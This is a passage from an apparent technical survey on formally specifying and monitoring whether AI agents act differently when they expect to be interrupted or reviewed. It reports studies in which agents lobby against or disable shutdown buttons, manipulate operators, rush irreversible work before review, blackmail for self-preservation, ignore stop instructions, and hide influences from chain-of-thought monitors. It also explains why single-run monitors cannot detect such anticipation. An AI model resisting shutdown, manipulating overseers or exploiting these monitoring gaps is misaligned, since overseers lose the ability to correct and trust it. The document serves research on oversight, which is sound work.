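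Relative integrity also does not rule out misbehaviour that never varies. An agent that always pays Mallory, regardless of the invoice, passes because its trusted inputs fully determine what it does. The paper treats this as a bug rather than a vulnerability. By the same reasoning, an agent that disables its stop button at the start of every job would pass. A stronger variant requires the reference to reproduce every run of the agent, so this agent fails if the reference never touches the button. But the reference must then include everything the agent may legitimately do, because any other behaviour, even a harmless improvement, counts as a violation.

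### Violations that later events can repair

Relative integrity is not hypersafety on finite runs, because later events can remove a violation. The proof uses a reference that can reproduce nothing and two short runs with no inputs, one with effect 0 and the other with effect 1. The runs have the same (empty) trusted inputs but different records, so the pair violates the property.

Now let both runs continue, with the user sending the message 0 in one and the message 1 in the other. The trusted inputs now differ, so the property no longer compares the two runs and the violation is gone.

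The no-anticipation clause avoids this problem because a later message cannot justify an earlier difference in actions. Anyone who adapts relative integrity to interruption has to either wait until both runs are complete or compare them step by step, as this clause does.

### Lining up runs that move at different speeds

An interrupted run falls behind the uninterrupted one even if the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers one box per step, and the observation function keeps the number of boxes delivered so far. Without an interruption, the count goes 1, 2, 3. If someone pauses the robot for two steps after the first box, it goes 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. Compared step by step, the runs differ at step 2.

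Programs that never stop have the same problem. *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties*, by Baumeister, Coenen and colleagues, describes a short program that sets a visible variable to 1 whatever the value of a secret. Depending on the secret, the program either writes the 1 directly or first stores it in a processor register, which takes an extra step. Someone who sees only the variable and has no clock learns nothing about the secret, but the program still counts as a violation in HyperLTL because HyperLTL compares runs in lockstep.

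One solution is to add a trajectory, a schedule that sets which runs advance and which wait at each moment. Two runs match if some trajectory keeps their observations equal throughout. In the robot example, the trajectory holds the uninterrupted run at one box while the robot in the other run is paused, then lets both runs continue. The trajectory must be fair, meaning it advances every run infinitely often. Otherwise a tester could hold one run at its first step forever and never reach a difference.

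Baumeister and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check every requirement with this much flexibility, even for systems with finitely many states, but they give algorithms for some useful classes. One class contains requirements that two runs go through the same phases in the same order, however long each phase lasts. The requirement on the robot's delivery counts belongs to this class.

Ignoring duration also hides some behaviour that designers would want to find. An agent that works at a tenth of its usual speed whenever an operator is watching still goes through the same phases. Designers can record outside events, such as the reviewer signing off, so that some delays change the order of events. They can also limit the lag. After a five-minute pause, for example, the interrupted run might have to stay within five and a half minutes of the uninterrupted run.

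### Resuming without repeating work

Waiting for the slower run helps only if both runs have the same work left, and a pause can change what work is left. *Distributional AGI Safety* points out that stopping one agent in a group is not enough, because it may have handed parts of its task to others. Operators also need to reliably track everything it started or delegated, both when they stop it and when they resume it. Suppose an agent asks another agent to make a payment, and an operator pauses only the first one. The payment goes through during the pause. When the first agent resumes, it finds no confirmation in its notes and orders the payment again.

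The comparison has to include the payments themselves, because a tester who compares only the first agent's payment orders might dismiss an extra order as a harmless retry. Once the payments are included, counting them is enough. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* uses such a count for an attack on a banking agent, in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The reference can pay at most once, so two payments prove a violation without further analysis of the runs.

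Restoring an agent from a saved copy can cause similar errors. The paper's example is a device that issues one-time passwords and counts how many it has issued. An attacker who can replace the stored counter with an earlier version can make the device issue the same password twice. Encrypting the counter doesn't prevent this, because the device encrypted the earlier version too. The remedy is to keep the counter's version number in memory that can't be set back to an old value. An agent restored from a saved copy would likewise need a record of its completed actions that the restoration doesn't roll back.

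Some differences after a pause are legitimate. A price may have changed, a login may have expired, or a deadline may have passed. The clean-resumption clause does not apply in these cases, because it compares only runs whose later inputs are the same.

### Interruptions on a schedule

Orseau and Armstrong end their paper with a case where the agent should act on a cue, unlike in the cases so far. If an agent is interrupted for an hour every night at 2 a.m., or is told in advance about a stop, people want it to prepare so that the stop does as little damage as possible to its current tasks. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

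Suppose that at 1 a.m. an agent has several ten-minute jobs and a three-hour job it cannot pause. It would start the long job at once unless a stop was scheduled, in which case it should do the short jobs first and start the long job at 3 a.m. If the timetable counts as a cue, this sensible plan violates the no-anticipation clause.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it gets −2 for each petrol car. The agent knows exactly when people will press the button, and by default it lobbies to delay the press. Holtman's correction gives the agent a reward at the moment of the press, equal to the difference between what it would have earned without the press and what it will earn from then on. The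 corrected agent stops lobbying, but it also plans as if the press will never come. In one simulation it gave up one time step of production to double the capacity of its petrol line, and people pressed the button before it had used the new capacity.

Designers could allow preparation by treating the timetable as part of the task. The clause would then not compare runs with different timetables, because their task inputs would differ. This would permit every reaction to the timetable, including bad ones. More narrowly, designers could exempt only a list of acceptable preparations, such as saving work and closing files, and require everything else to match. That still wouldn't allow the agent to postpone the three-hour job. To allow that, they could require the agent to behave like a reference agent that knows the timetable and prepares in an approved way.

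None of these options determines which preparations are good. The agent that hurries to move batch C before a review also limits the damage a stop would do to its task. Finishing early helps if the stop is for maintenance, but it defeats the purpose of a stop meant to let a person check the work before anything irreversible happens. The pair of runs could look exactly the same in both cases, so the designers have to specify what each kind of interruption is for.

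### What an indifferent agent can still do

The comparison of runs can also be too weak, because an agent can behave the same with and without interruptions and still be unsafe to deploy. It might ignore its stop button, like a robot whose button is disconnected. It might also break the button by accident, or do the same harm in both runs.

In further simulations of Holtman's factory, the indifferent agent could press or disable the button itself at step 3. When either action reduced that step's car production by 1%, it did neither. When production stayed the same, it had no preference between working normally, pressing the button and disabling it. When production rose by 1%, it always pressed or disabled the button. The correction removes the agent's incentive to influence the press for its own sake, but any other incentive to touch the button remains, however small. Holtman therefore advises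 building the button so that interfering with it always uses up some of the agent's resources.

The same agent neglects whatever it will need only after the press. In another simulation, a fault was going to destroy its ability to build electric cars at step 10. It could have prevented this by giving up one car, but didn't. After the press, it built electric cars for three steps and then built nothing. It was also indifferent between building a second production line that it could stop and one that nobody could stop, as long as they cost the same. Holtman fixed both problems with a large penalty for letting the agent's prospects after a press fall below a minimum. Applying only 90% of the original correction also fixed the problem with the second line, but gave the agent a weak incentive to lobby again.

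Harm that is the same in both runs is harder to deal with, because it has nothing to do with interruptions. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which may shape the conversation so that the user never wants to leave. If it does this whether or not it has seen any sign that the user might switch it off, the paired runs match.

### Shutdown instructability

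Carey and Everitt propose a requirement that covers this case, called shutdown instructability. In their model, the agent first makes some decisions, a human then either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent decides how to respond. U is how good the result is for the human, with 0 as a neutral level. The agent has to meet three conditions:

- It is obedient, meaning that it would certainly shut down if the human requested it.
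- It ensures vigilance, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can see, letting the agent continue has a lower expected U than shutting it down.
- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down has an expected U of at least 0.

These conditions guarantee that the agent does not harm the human on average. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks the agent to shut down, and the obedient agent does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So the expected U is at least what it would be if the agent always shut down, which is at least 0 under the caution condition.

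Caution is required because an agent could make itself indispensable. If switching an agent off would black out a city, a vigilant human may never ask it to shut down, and the agent can keep doing damage slightly less bad than a blackout. Obedience concerns what would happen if the human asked, even if they never do. A weaker version covers only requests that people actually make, and an agent could satisfy it by making sure nobody makes one.

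Indifference does not guarantee vigilance. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the operator wants shutdown half the time and, unless manipulated, asks for it exactly when they want it. The agent can get some extra reward by manipulating the operator into sometimes not asking. An agent trained to be indifferent to the request still does this, and then obeys whatever request it gets. The expected U is −1/4, so the operator would have been better off shutting the agent down from the start.

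Shutdown instructability is much harder to check than equality between runs. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers could specify this exactly, they could build an agent that maximises it. Vigilance also depends as much on the person as on the agent, so a chatbot that meets the condition with an attentive user may fail it with a tired one. A tester can compare two runs without knowing any of this, which is a good reason to keep the comparison even though it guarantees less.

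### When equality asks too much

An agent should sometimes change its behaviour because it was interrupted. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that a human's request to stop is evidence that continuing could be very harmful, and that a well-designed agent should take this into account. For example, if someone has just pulled a robot back from a glass door, the robot should perhaps not walk straight at the door again when released, even though clean resumption seems to require it to. This conflict remains if the stop is the only information the robot receives, but disappears if the operator also tells it about the glass, because that is a new task input.

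The paper's conditions also let an agent cause shutdown requests, but strict equality allows this in few cases. An agent may ask to be stopped because of something it has found in its work, but not because it has just read that an operator is available to stop it.

Indifference can also make an agent less useful. Cullen and colleagues train agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts, which means bringing about each possible length equally often. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adapts an example from their work in which a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five and then collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so there is no limit to how many it can miss out on. Neutrality is stricter than the no-anticipation clause, which lets an agent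 extend its runs if it does so with or without a cue. But both make the agent disregard something that would help it plan.

### One requirement among several

If the comparison is criticized as too weak, its defenders can reply that it is only one of several conditions an agent must meet. Obedience rules out an agent that ignores its button. Rules about single runs, such as never touching the button and never starting anything that cannot be stopped, cover much of what went wrong in the car factory. Caution and vigilance, as far as anyone can assess them, deal with harm that is the same in both runs. The comparison rules out the one kind of agent these other conditions can miss, which breaks no rule in any single run but acts differently when it expects a stop.

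Combining requirements takes care when each one can be satisfied by a different matching run. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes an attack of this kind on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions confidential. The attacker runs a transfer as a simulation, never commits it, and learns from the result whether the sender has enough money. One reference run reveals the same information and another has the same effects (none), so separate tests of secrecy and integrity both pass, even though no single reference run matches the attack in both respects.

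The same gap could appear when an agent resumes after an interruption. Suppose it botches a transfer and reports success. Its effects match an uninterrupted run in which it botched the transfer and reported the failure, and its report matches a different one in which the transfer went well. Requiring a single uninterrupted run that matches both the effects and the report closes the gap.

This reply does not answer the objection that equality is too strict, because adding requirements can only make a specification stricter. The designers have to loosen the comparison by changing the observation function or the conditions under which two runs count as comparable. Each exception also gives the agent some freedom it could misuse. For example, if the agent may postpone work because a stop is coming, the comparison will not reveal whether it is postponing the work it least wants checked.

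## Why one run cannot show that the property holds

The comparison needs two runs, whatever the observation function keeps, but the people who oversee a working agent usually have one at a time. A monitor is a program or person that checks the records of runs for violations. A short proof shows that checking one record at a time is enough for a trace property but not for the no-anticipation clause.

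### A run always agrees with itself

The clause requires any two runs with the same task inputs to contain the same actions until a signal arrives, even if the agent received different cues. If a system can produce only one run, r, then r can only be compared with itself. The actions necessarily match, so the system meets the clause, however suspicious r looks.

A monitor that receives only one run and never raises a false alarm can never raise any alarm, so it misses every violation. A false alarm is an alarm about a system that meets the clause. For any run r, the system that produces only r meets the clause, so an alarm about r would be false if that system had produced it.

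The argument works even if we replace the system with only one run with an agent that, like a real one, has to respond to whatever inputs it gets. For any run in which no signal arrives, we can describe an agent that ignores all cues and takes the recorded actions whenever it receives the recorded task inputs. For other task inputs, it follows some fixed rule that also ignores cues. This agent can respond to any input, meets the clause, and produces the recorded run.

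In the batch-transfer example, a monitor needs both runs to detect the violation. In the run with a notice of a review, the agent reads the notice and starts with C, the batch that nobody can undo. An agent that starts every job with C would produce the same record, and the clause permits that agent. In the run without a notice, the agent works in the order A, B, C. That record could come from an agent that always uses this order or from one that rushes to C when it expects a review.

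No number of runs can show that an agent meets the clause, although two can be enough to show a violation. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues point out in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) that a monitor of this kind can never determine whether it has observed everything the system can do. For example, the agent might react to a notice worded in a way that nobody has tried.

Clean resumption is even harder to test when it requires every interrupted run to have an uninterrupted counterpart. Finite evidence cannot refute this requirement, and Stucki and colleagues prove that finite evidence also cannot confirm a large class of requirements of this form, because later runs may lack a counterpart.

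In *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues built monitors that take in several runs, either in parallel or one after another with or without a known limit on their number. For an agent, parallel monitoring could mean running a second copy that never receives the notice. Sequential monitoring means keeping records of earlier jobs and comparing each new job with them.

### The same run from a safe and an unsafe agent

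So far, a single differing action has counted as a violation. For a language model that samples its words, we have to use the probabilistic version of the clause, under which the cue must not change the probability of any action. An unlikely action in a single run is not by itself evidence of a violation, because the action may be just as unlikely without the cue.

The agent that starts with batch C with probability 0.9 when it reads a notice and 1/3 when it doesn't is unsafe. Suppose we see one run, in which there was a notice and the agent started with C. A safe agent that always picks its first batch with equal probability would have done this with probability 1/3, so the run favours the unsafe agent by a factor of 0.9 ÷ (1/3) = 2.7. But another safe agent starts with C with probability 0.9 whether or not there is a notice. It would have done this with the same probability as the unsafe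 agent, so the factor is 1.

There is always a safe agent like this. Let p(a | x, c) be the probability that the unsafe agent takes action a, given everything else it has received and done, x, and the cues, c. If the observed run contained the cues c₀, define a new agent by

q(a | x, c) = p(a | x, c₀) for every c

The new agent always behaves as the unsafe agent would after receiving c₀. It ignores the actual cues, so it meets the clause, and at every step it gives the observed run the same probability as the unsafe agent does.

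This also means more runs of the same kind don't help. A thousand jobs that all came with the notice would give a very precise estimate of the 0.9, but the tester would still know nothing about the 1/3. The tester needs runs from both conditions, and even then the evidence is only statistical.

### What a scheduling assistant may reveal

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain, Chen and Maple, October 2026) proves the single-run result and a version of the probabilistic one for language-model agents. The paper is about disclosure, and none of its experiments involves an interruption. In its main example, a user lets an assistant share which calendar slots are free, but not why the others are busy. If two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must disclose the same things in both, whatever the hidden reasons are. This requirement has the same form as the no-anticipation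 clause, with the hidden reasons in place of the cue, so the proofs also apply to interruption, but the measured rates do not.

A solver automatically found a pair of three-step runs that were used to test monitors. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so neither run contains a faulty step.

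Nine language models then judged the pair one action at a time, in 30 trials each (ten variants of the scenario, repeated three times). Eight models blocked nothing, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in 3 trials. In 30 harmless control trials per model, Kimi also blocked an action in 1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2, so Pandey and colleagues attributed Kimi's blocks to general caution. All nine models stopped an obvious violation, forwarding information to an outsider, in 30 of 30 trials, so they were not simply approving everything.

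When the same models saw both runs together, eight of them caught the violation in 30 of 30 trials. Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17.

The first part of this result was largely predictable, because no judge, however capable, could have done well on single actions without also blocking harmless ones. The second part is more informative, because Llama's 17 shows that a model can see both runs and still miss the difference. But the paper reports the paired test only for violating pairs, so it's hard to say how often the paired judges would object to a harmless pair. The judges also ran at temperature 0, so the three repetitions mostly measure stability, and the evidence is really about ten variants of one scenario.

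Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six published guardrails for agents and found none that compares two runs. They judged each guardrail by its published design, without running its code. In a small scheduling program built on LangGraph, a common framework for agents, their guard allowed all three steps whether the hidden reason was a meeting or an interview.

Agents don't necessarily misbehave just because a monitor can't detect misbehavior. To check an agent that might, an experiment ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant 80 times, keeping the free slots fixed and varying only the hidden reason. No run showed a leak, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the leak rate at 95% confidence for the task and reasons tested. The experiment also required the assistant to share slots in most runs, because an assistant that refused to answer would otherwise pass.

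Their initial analysis had found a statistically significant leak that persisted across random seeds. When they read the raw outputs, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots under both conditions. The program that extracted text features had been counting a word, and the phrasing around it happened to differ between the conditions. A test of interruption could easily go wrong in the same way. An agent that reads about a review may write "noted, a review is planned" in its log and then move the batches in its usual order. A tester who counts the word "review" would find a large and repeatable difference between the runs, even though the order of the batches never changed.

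### Failures that do show in one run

A single run is enough to show some violations. If an agent deletes its stop script, it breaks the ban on tampering in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whatever happens in other runs. Stucki and colleagues observe that a requirement a monitor can refute from one run is not a proper hyperproperty, even if someone has written it as a comparison.

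Failures to stop are also visible in a single run. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the agent had already confirmed the signature in 60.8% of failures on recorded developer conversations, 25.1% of those on software bugs and 11.4% of those on command-line tasks. A monitor has to look for more than explicit refusals or postponements, which made up only 17% of failures on software bugs and 29% on command-line tasks. In most of the other failures, the agent simply issued the next command.

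A run can also contain a violation even when no single action is one. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the model Qwen3-30B disclosed more calendar information in total than the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs, though every individual step was allowed. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's task, the violation still occurred in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures over the run eliminated the violations and blocked none of the harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never committed the violation. For interruption, a similar guard could count how much irreversible work an agent has begun without a checkpoint. This would be useful, but it would do nothing about an agent that reorders its work only when it expects a review.

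### Stricter rules for single runs

If comparing runs takes too much computation, designers can look for an ordinary rule that implies the relational one. Wayne (2024), in the newsletter post *Hyperproperties*, calls this cheating and recommends trying it first. In his example, a client's system moved from one state to another when a condition P held or, if a flag was set, when a condition Q held. The client wanted the flag to make the system move more readily. Wayne suggests checking that no input makes P true and Q false, instead of comparing runs with and without the flag. This check misses a program that mistakenly keeps using P after someone sets the flag, but it takes far less computation. Wayne roughly estimates that a system with a million states needs about a million checks for an ordinary property and a trillion for a property about pairs.

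To guarantee the no-anticipation clause, such a rule must allow only one course of action for each set of task inputs, up to the point where a signal arrives. If it allowed two runs with the same task inputs but different actions, an agent could produce both, which would pass the rule but break the clause. In the batch-transfer example, the rule has to pick one of the six possible orders, say A, B, C. An agent that always works in the order B, A, C complies with the clause, but the rule flags every job it does.

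These false alarms can be worth accepting. If the instructions already fix the order of the batches, a departure from that order is itself a mistake. This fits a theorem by Pandey and colleagues that monitoring single runs is enough when the other rules leave the agent no choices that hidden information could influence. This approach is much less attractive for an agent that writes emails or code, because fixing every choice in advance would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

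A cruder rule is to block everything that might depend on the forbidden information. Under this rule, the scheduling assistant could disclose nothing once it has read why a slot is busy. For interruption, the rule would halt any agent that has read a notice of a review, even if it would have carried on as normal. A milder rule would require a person's approval for irreversible actions after the agent has read such a notice. This would have saved the original records in the batch-transfer example. An agent following the milder rule could still violate the clause by swapping A and B in response to the notice, but perhaps few designers would mind that.

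### What access to the agent adds

The impossibility result applies to a monitor that has no information except the run. Stucki and colleagues call this black-box monitoring. Their gray-box monitors also use knowledge of what the system can do, so their verdicts only have to be correct for systems that fit this knowledge. Suppose the developers know from the agent's code that it always starts with A when there is no notice. Then a single run in which there is a notice and the agent starts with C proves a violation, because the code already shows how the agent would have started without the notice.

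With a language model, the developers can create the missing run. They take the record up to the agent's first choice, delete the notice, and have the model continue. If they can read the model's probabilities, they can compare the probability of starting with C in each case without sampling. The probabilistic theorem by Pandey and colleagues explicitly assumes that the monitor can't access these probabilities.

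Program analysis cannot always settle the question, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs with complete precision. The monitors that Stucki and colleagues describe may therefore return "inconclusive" as well as a pass or a failure. A reading of a model's internal activity could show that the model has registered the notice, but not that its choice depends on it. Showing that would require changing or removing the internal signal and seeing whether the choice changes, which is again a comparison.

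### When the agent writes about the interruption

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. If the record of the run that starts with C includes the sentence "A reviewer may stop this after one batch, so I will do C first," it would be odd to ignore it.

Strictly speaking, the impossibility proof still applies, because the written reasoning is part of the run. An agent could write that sentence in every job, with or without a notice, and always start with C. We discount this possibility because we assume that models' reasoning usually has something to do with their choices. The sentence is evidence to the extent that this assumption is true, and researchers can test the assumption.

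*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reasoning that mentions a cue, reasoning that states a decision to act on the cue, and an answer that actually depends on the cue. The no-anticipation clause concerns only the dependence. An agent can mention a review and then do exactly what it would have done anyway.

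A motive that a model states in its reasoning can have little effect on what it does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which four models appeared to blackmail someone to preserve themselves. For each model, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They had the model continue 100 times from the point of each sentence, to see how the outcome changed when that sentence's content was absent. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove and had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

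This is a good reason not to take a model's stated motive at face value, but it doesn't show that the models were indifferent to their own survival. The experiment removed sentences from the reasoning but left the scenario in the prompt, where the threat could influence the decision even if the model didn't write about it. A test for anticipation would have to remove the notice itself.

Agents that fail to stop often give no reason. Biyani and colleagues had a separate model label the reasons in the failures they recorded. It found no stated justification in 52.1% of failures on software bugs, 23.9% on command-line tasks and 9.1% on developer conversations. In other cases, the text strongly suggests a motive. Kimi K3, told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues caution that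 such labels don't establish the underlying motive, but a tester can still use a sentence like this to choose which cue to vary first.

### When it doesn't

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, give the most direct evidence on how reassuring it is when a model's reasoning never mentions the notice. They ran seven models on the same tasks with and without a nudge, such as a passing remark about an airline's labour practices in a request to choose a flight. Where the nudge changed the choice, a monitoring model was told exactly which nudge to look for and checked the reasoning for its influence.

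The monitor detected the influence in only 16% of the cases where the influence had changed an everyday choice between two options, and in 93% of the cases where it had changed the choice of software library in a coding task. When a model picked up a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to example questions, the detection rate averaged 5% for six of the seven models and was 75% for the seventh, Grok 3 Mini.

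These rates determine how much silence is worth. As an illustration, suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a notice did or didn't influence a choice, and the monitor never reports an influence that isn't there. If the monitor finds nothing, the probability of an influence becomes

(1 − d) / ((1 − d) + 1)

where d is the detection rate. With d = 0.93 it falls from 50% to about 7%, which is real reassurance. With d = 0.16 it falls to 46%, and the tester has learned almost nothing. Nobody has measured d for notices of interruption in these experiments, so it's unclear which figure is closer.

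Detection may be more likely when a model has to reason to act on the cue. Duzan and Stickland split some nudges into chains of facts that the model had to connect, and detection on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. An agent that has to work out which of its batches is irreversible might therefore reveal more than one that only hurries. But the strongest models didn't have to reason in writing until the chains reached 15 links, compared with 6 for the others, so this protection may weaken as models improve. A well-meant instruction can also reduce detection. When the system prompt included an instruction to focus on practical factors, detection on the everyday choices fell to 5%, while the nudges changed almost as many choices as before.

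The way an agent learns about an interruption probably also makes it less likely to say that the interruption influenced it. Gema and colleagues gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a summary or as raw material such as emails. When their answers followed the preference, all the models stated their decision to follow it less often if the information came from a tool, and less often if they had to infer the preference. The tool effect ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this effect by at most 0.07. The models disclosed least when they had to infer the preference from a tool result, and an agent that finds out about a review from a calendar entry or an email thread is in the same position.

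Monitors also need the reasoning, because the final answer leaves out more than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints. When the reasoning mentioned a hint's influence, the answer left it out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned that influence.

If a reward depends on what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers the reward, which makes its silence on a subject harder to interpret. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the function that computes its rewards. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The exposure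 doesn't prove that any of these models learned to leave things out. It doesn't affect the audit of Sonnet 4.6's scheduling, which compared the slots the assistant offered and didn't rely on its reasoning.

An influence that a model's reasoning never mentions can still leave traces in it. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer, and for each one picked a piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual because the hint had slightly biased many steps. The hint also made the word "Wait", which often marks a model's second thoughts, appear 30% less often. This drop can't be detected in a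 single piece of reasoning, which may contain few second thoughts for ordinary reasons, so finding it took repeated samples with and without the hint.

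## Proving or building in the property when the system can be modelled

A developer who has a model of the agent, meaning a description of how it responds to every possible input, can examine runs that never happened as well as the actual runs available to a monitor. If the model is small enough, a computer can check every pair of runs and prove that the agent meets the no-anticipation clause.

### Two copies side by side

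The usual method is self-composition. *Secure information flow by self-composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011) combines a program with a renamed copy of itself, which reduces a requirement on two runs of the program to an ordinary safety property of the combined program. One run of the combined program contains two runs of the original, so tools that only handle single runs can check this property.

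For the no-anticipation clause, the combined system gives both copies of the agent the same task inputs, lets their cues differ, and compares their actions at each step. The comparison ends if a signal arrives in either copy. The agent meets the clause exactly when the combined system can never reach a step where the actions differ. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, can determine whether such a step is reachable.

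The batch-transfer agent is simple enough to check by hand. It has to move batches A, B and C, and the transfer of C cannot be undone. Its model has nine states. One is the start state, and the other eight cover each combination of whether the agent has read a notice of a review and how many batches it has moved, from zero to three. The agent moves the batches in the order A, B, C if it has read no notice, and C, A, B if it has.

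Two copies of this model have 9 × 9 = 81 pairs of states, but they can reach only 17 of them because they move in step. These are the pair of start states and, at each of the four stages, the four combinations of notice and no notice. The search finds a violation almost at once:

| Step | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads its instructions and no notice | Reads its instructions and a notice | Task inputs match, so the search continues |
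| 2 | Moves A | Moves C | Actions differ |

The checker prints this pair of runs as its counterexample. If the developers correct only the first choice, so that the agent works in the order A, C, B when it has read a notice, the search gets past the first batch but finds a difference at the second, where one run has B and the other has C. If they make the agent use the order A, B, C whether or not it has read a notice, the search checks all 17 pairs without finding a difference, which proves the clause for this model.

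*Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* applies the method in TLA+, a specification language that cannot directly express requirements that relate several runs. In its example, two threads each add 1 to a shared counter by reading it and then writing back the new value. The checker runs two copies of this program and finds a pair of runs where the counter ends at 1 in one copy and 2 in the other. The same approach works for any k-safety requirement, using k copies.

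Checking pairs of states can require far fewer checks than squaring the number of states suggests. Suppose there are 20 batches and the instructions can put them in any order. The agent could have moved any of 2²⁰ sets of batches, with or without a notice, which makes about 2 million states and 4.4 trillion pairs. But the search stops at the first difference between the two copies, so until then both have moved the same batches, and only about 4 million pairs need checking.

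### What the logics can express and what checking costs

If designers write the clause in HyperLTL, a tool can build the copies for them. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* describes one, MCHyper, which copies the system once for each run in the formula and adds a small circuit that detects violations.

The formula has to fit the order in which the modelled agent reads and acts. The no-anticipation clause assumes that the agent reads each task input before it acts, so the actions may differ at the step where the task inputs first differ. The survey has a similar formula, called independence, but its systems choose each output before they see that step's input, so the outputs must match at that step too. Applying the survey's formula to an agent that reads first will cause false alarms, while applying the no-anticipation clause to a system that acts first will leave one step in which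 a cue can have an effect undetected.

An algorithm can check any HyperLTL formula on any finite model, but the memory needed depends on the formula's quantifiers. The no-anticipation clause uses only "for all runs", and checking such formulas takes essentially just enough memory to store the current pair of states. Relative integrity and one version of clean resumption also require a matching run to exist. With this one switch from "for all" to "there exists", the memory needed can grow as a polynomial in the number of states, and each further switch adds an exponential.

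These complexity figures are in terms of the number of states, and a program with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ of them. Clarkson and colleagues described the algorithm in their 2014 prototype as impractical for real-world programs because its complexity is exponential in the size of the program.

Some related questions have no general algorithm:

| Question | Formulas that only say "for all runs" | Formulas that say "for all runs there exists a run" |
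|---|---|---|
| Does this finite model meet the formula? | Decidable | Decidable, at a higher cost |
| Can any set of runs meet the formula? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Can any agent meet the formula, whatever its inputs? | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Does this finite model meet the formula if runs may move at different speeds? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The second question matters to designers who want to know whether their requirements contradict each other. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) shows for which formulas an algorithm can answer it. It also shows that an algorithm can decide whether one "for all" formula implies another. Designers could use such an algorithm to confirm that a stricter rule, chosen because it is easier to test, guarantees no anticipation.

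The third question is about finding an agent instead of checking one. This question is undecidable in general, but an algorithm can solve an easier version called controller synthesis. The algorithm starts with a model of everything the agent might do and removes choices until the requirement holds. In the batch-transfer example, designers could first keep only the orders that leave C until last, which are A-B-C and B-A-C. The no-anticipation clause allows only one course of action for each set of task inputs, so the algorithm would then remove either one of these orders.

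When runs move at different speeds, Baumeister and colleagues check requirements about phases by giving every state a twin where a run can wait for any number of steps. This doubles the size of the model, which an ordinary HyperLTL checker can then check. They used this method to verify compiler optimisations and a protocol for communication between chips.

HyperLTL cannot express probabilities, so checking agents that act at random requires a probabilistic logic, such as the one in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*. If the transfer agent picks batches at random, the checker has to compare the probabilities of its choices with and without the notice at only four points: before the first batch, and after each of the three possible first batches. It can skip the last batch because only one option remains. An agent with hidden memory is harder to check, because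 the same visible history can leave it in different internal states.

### Learned policies

These methods need a finite model. A Q-learning agent's table already specifies what it does in every state, so developers only have to model its environment. A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to list its states.

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL to train policies instead of checking them. It scores a group of runs by how far they are from breaking a formula and uses the score as the reward. If something must always hold, the score is the lowest value at any step, so good steps can't make up for a bad one. In the main example, a firefighter and a medic cross a burning grid. They have to stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire there.

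This training makes it more likely that the policies satisfy the formula, but it doesn't prove that they do. The method also learns a separate policy for each run in the formula, which makes sense for different agents, such as a firefighter and a medic. The no-anticipation clause compares two runs of the same agent, so developers would have to use one policy for both runs. Even then, the policy might ignore only the kinds of cue that appeared in training.

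### A processor with interrupts

Researchers have proved properties of pairs of runs for real systems. *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* mentions that the developers of the seL4 operating system proved it noninterfering. The proof closest in subject to safe interruptibility is in *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (Busi, Noorman and colleagues, 2020), which compares what an attacker can learn from a small processor called Sancus with and without interrupts.

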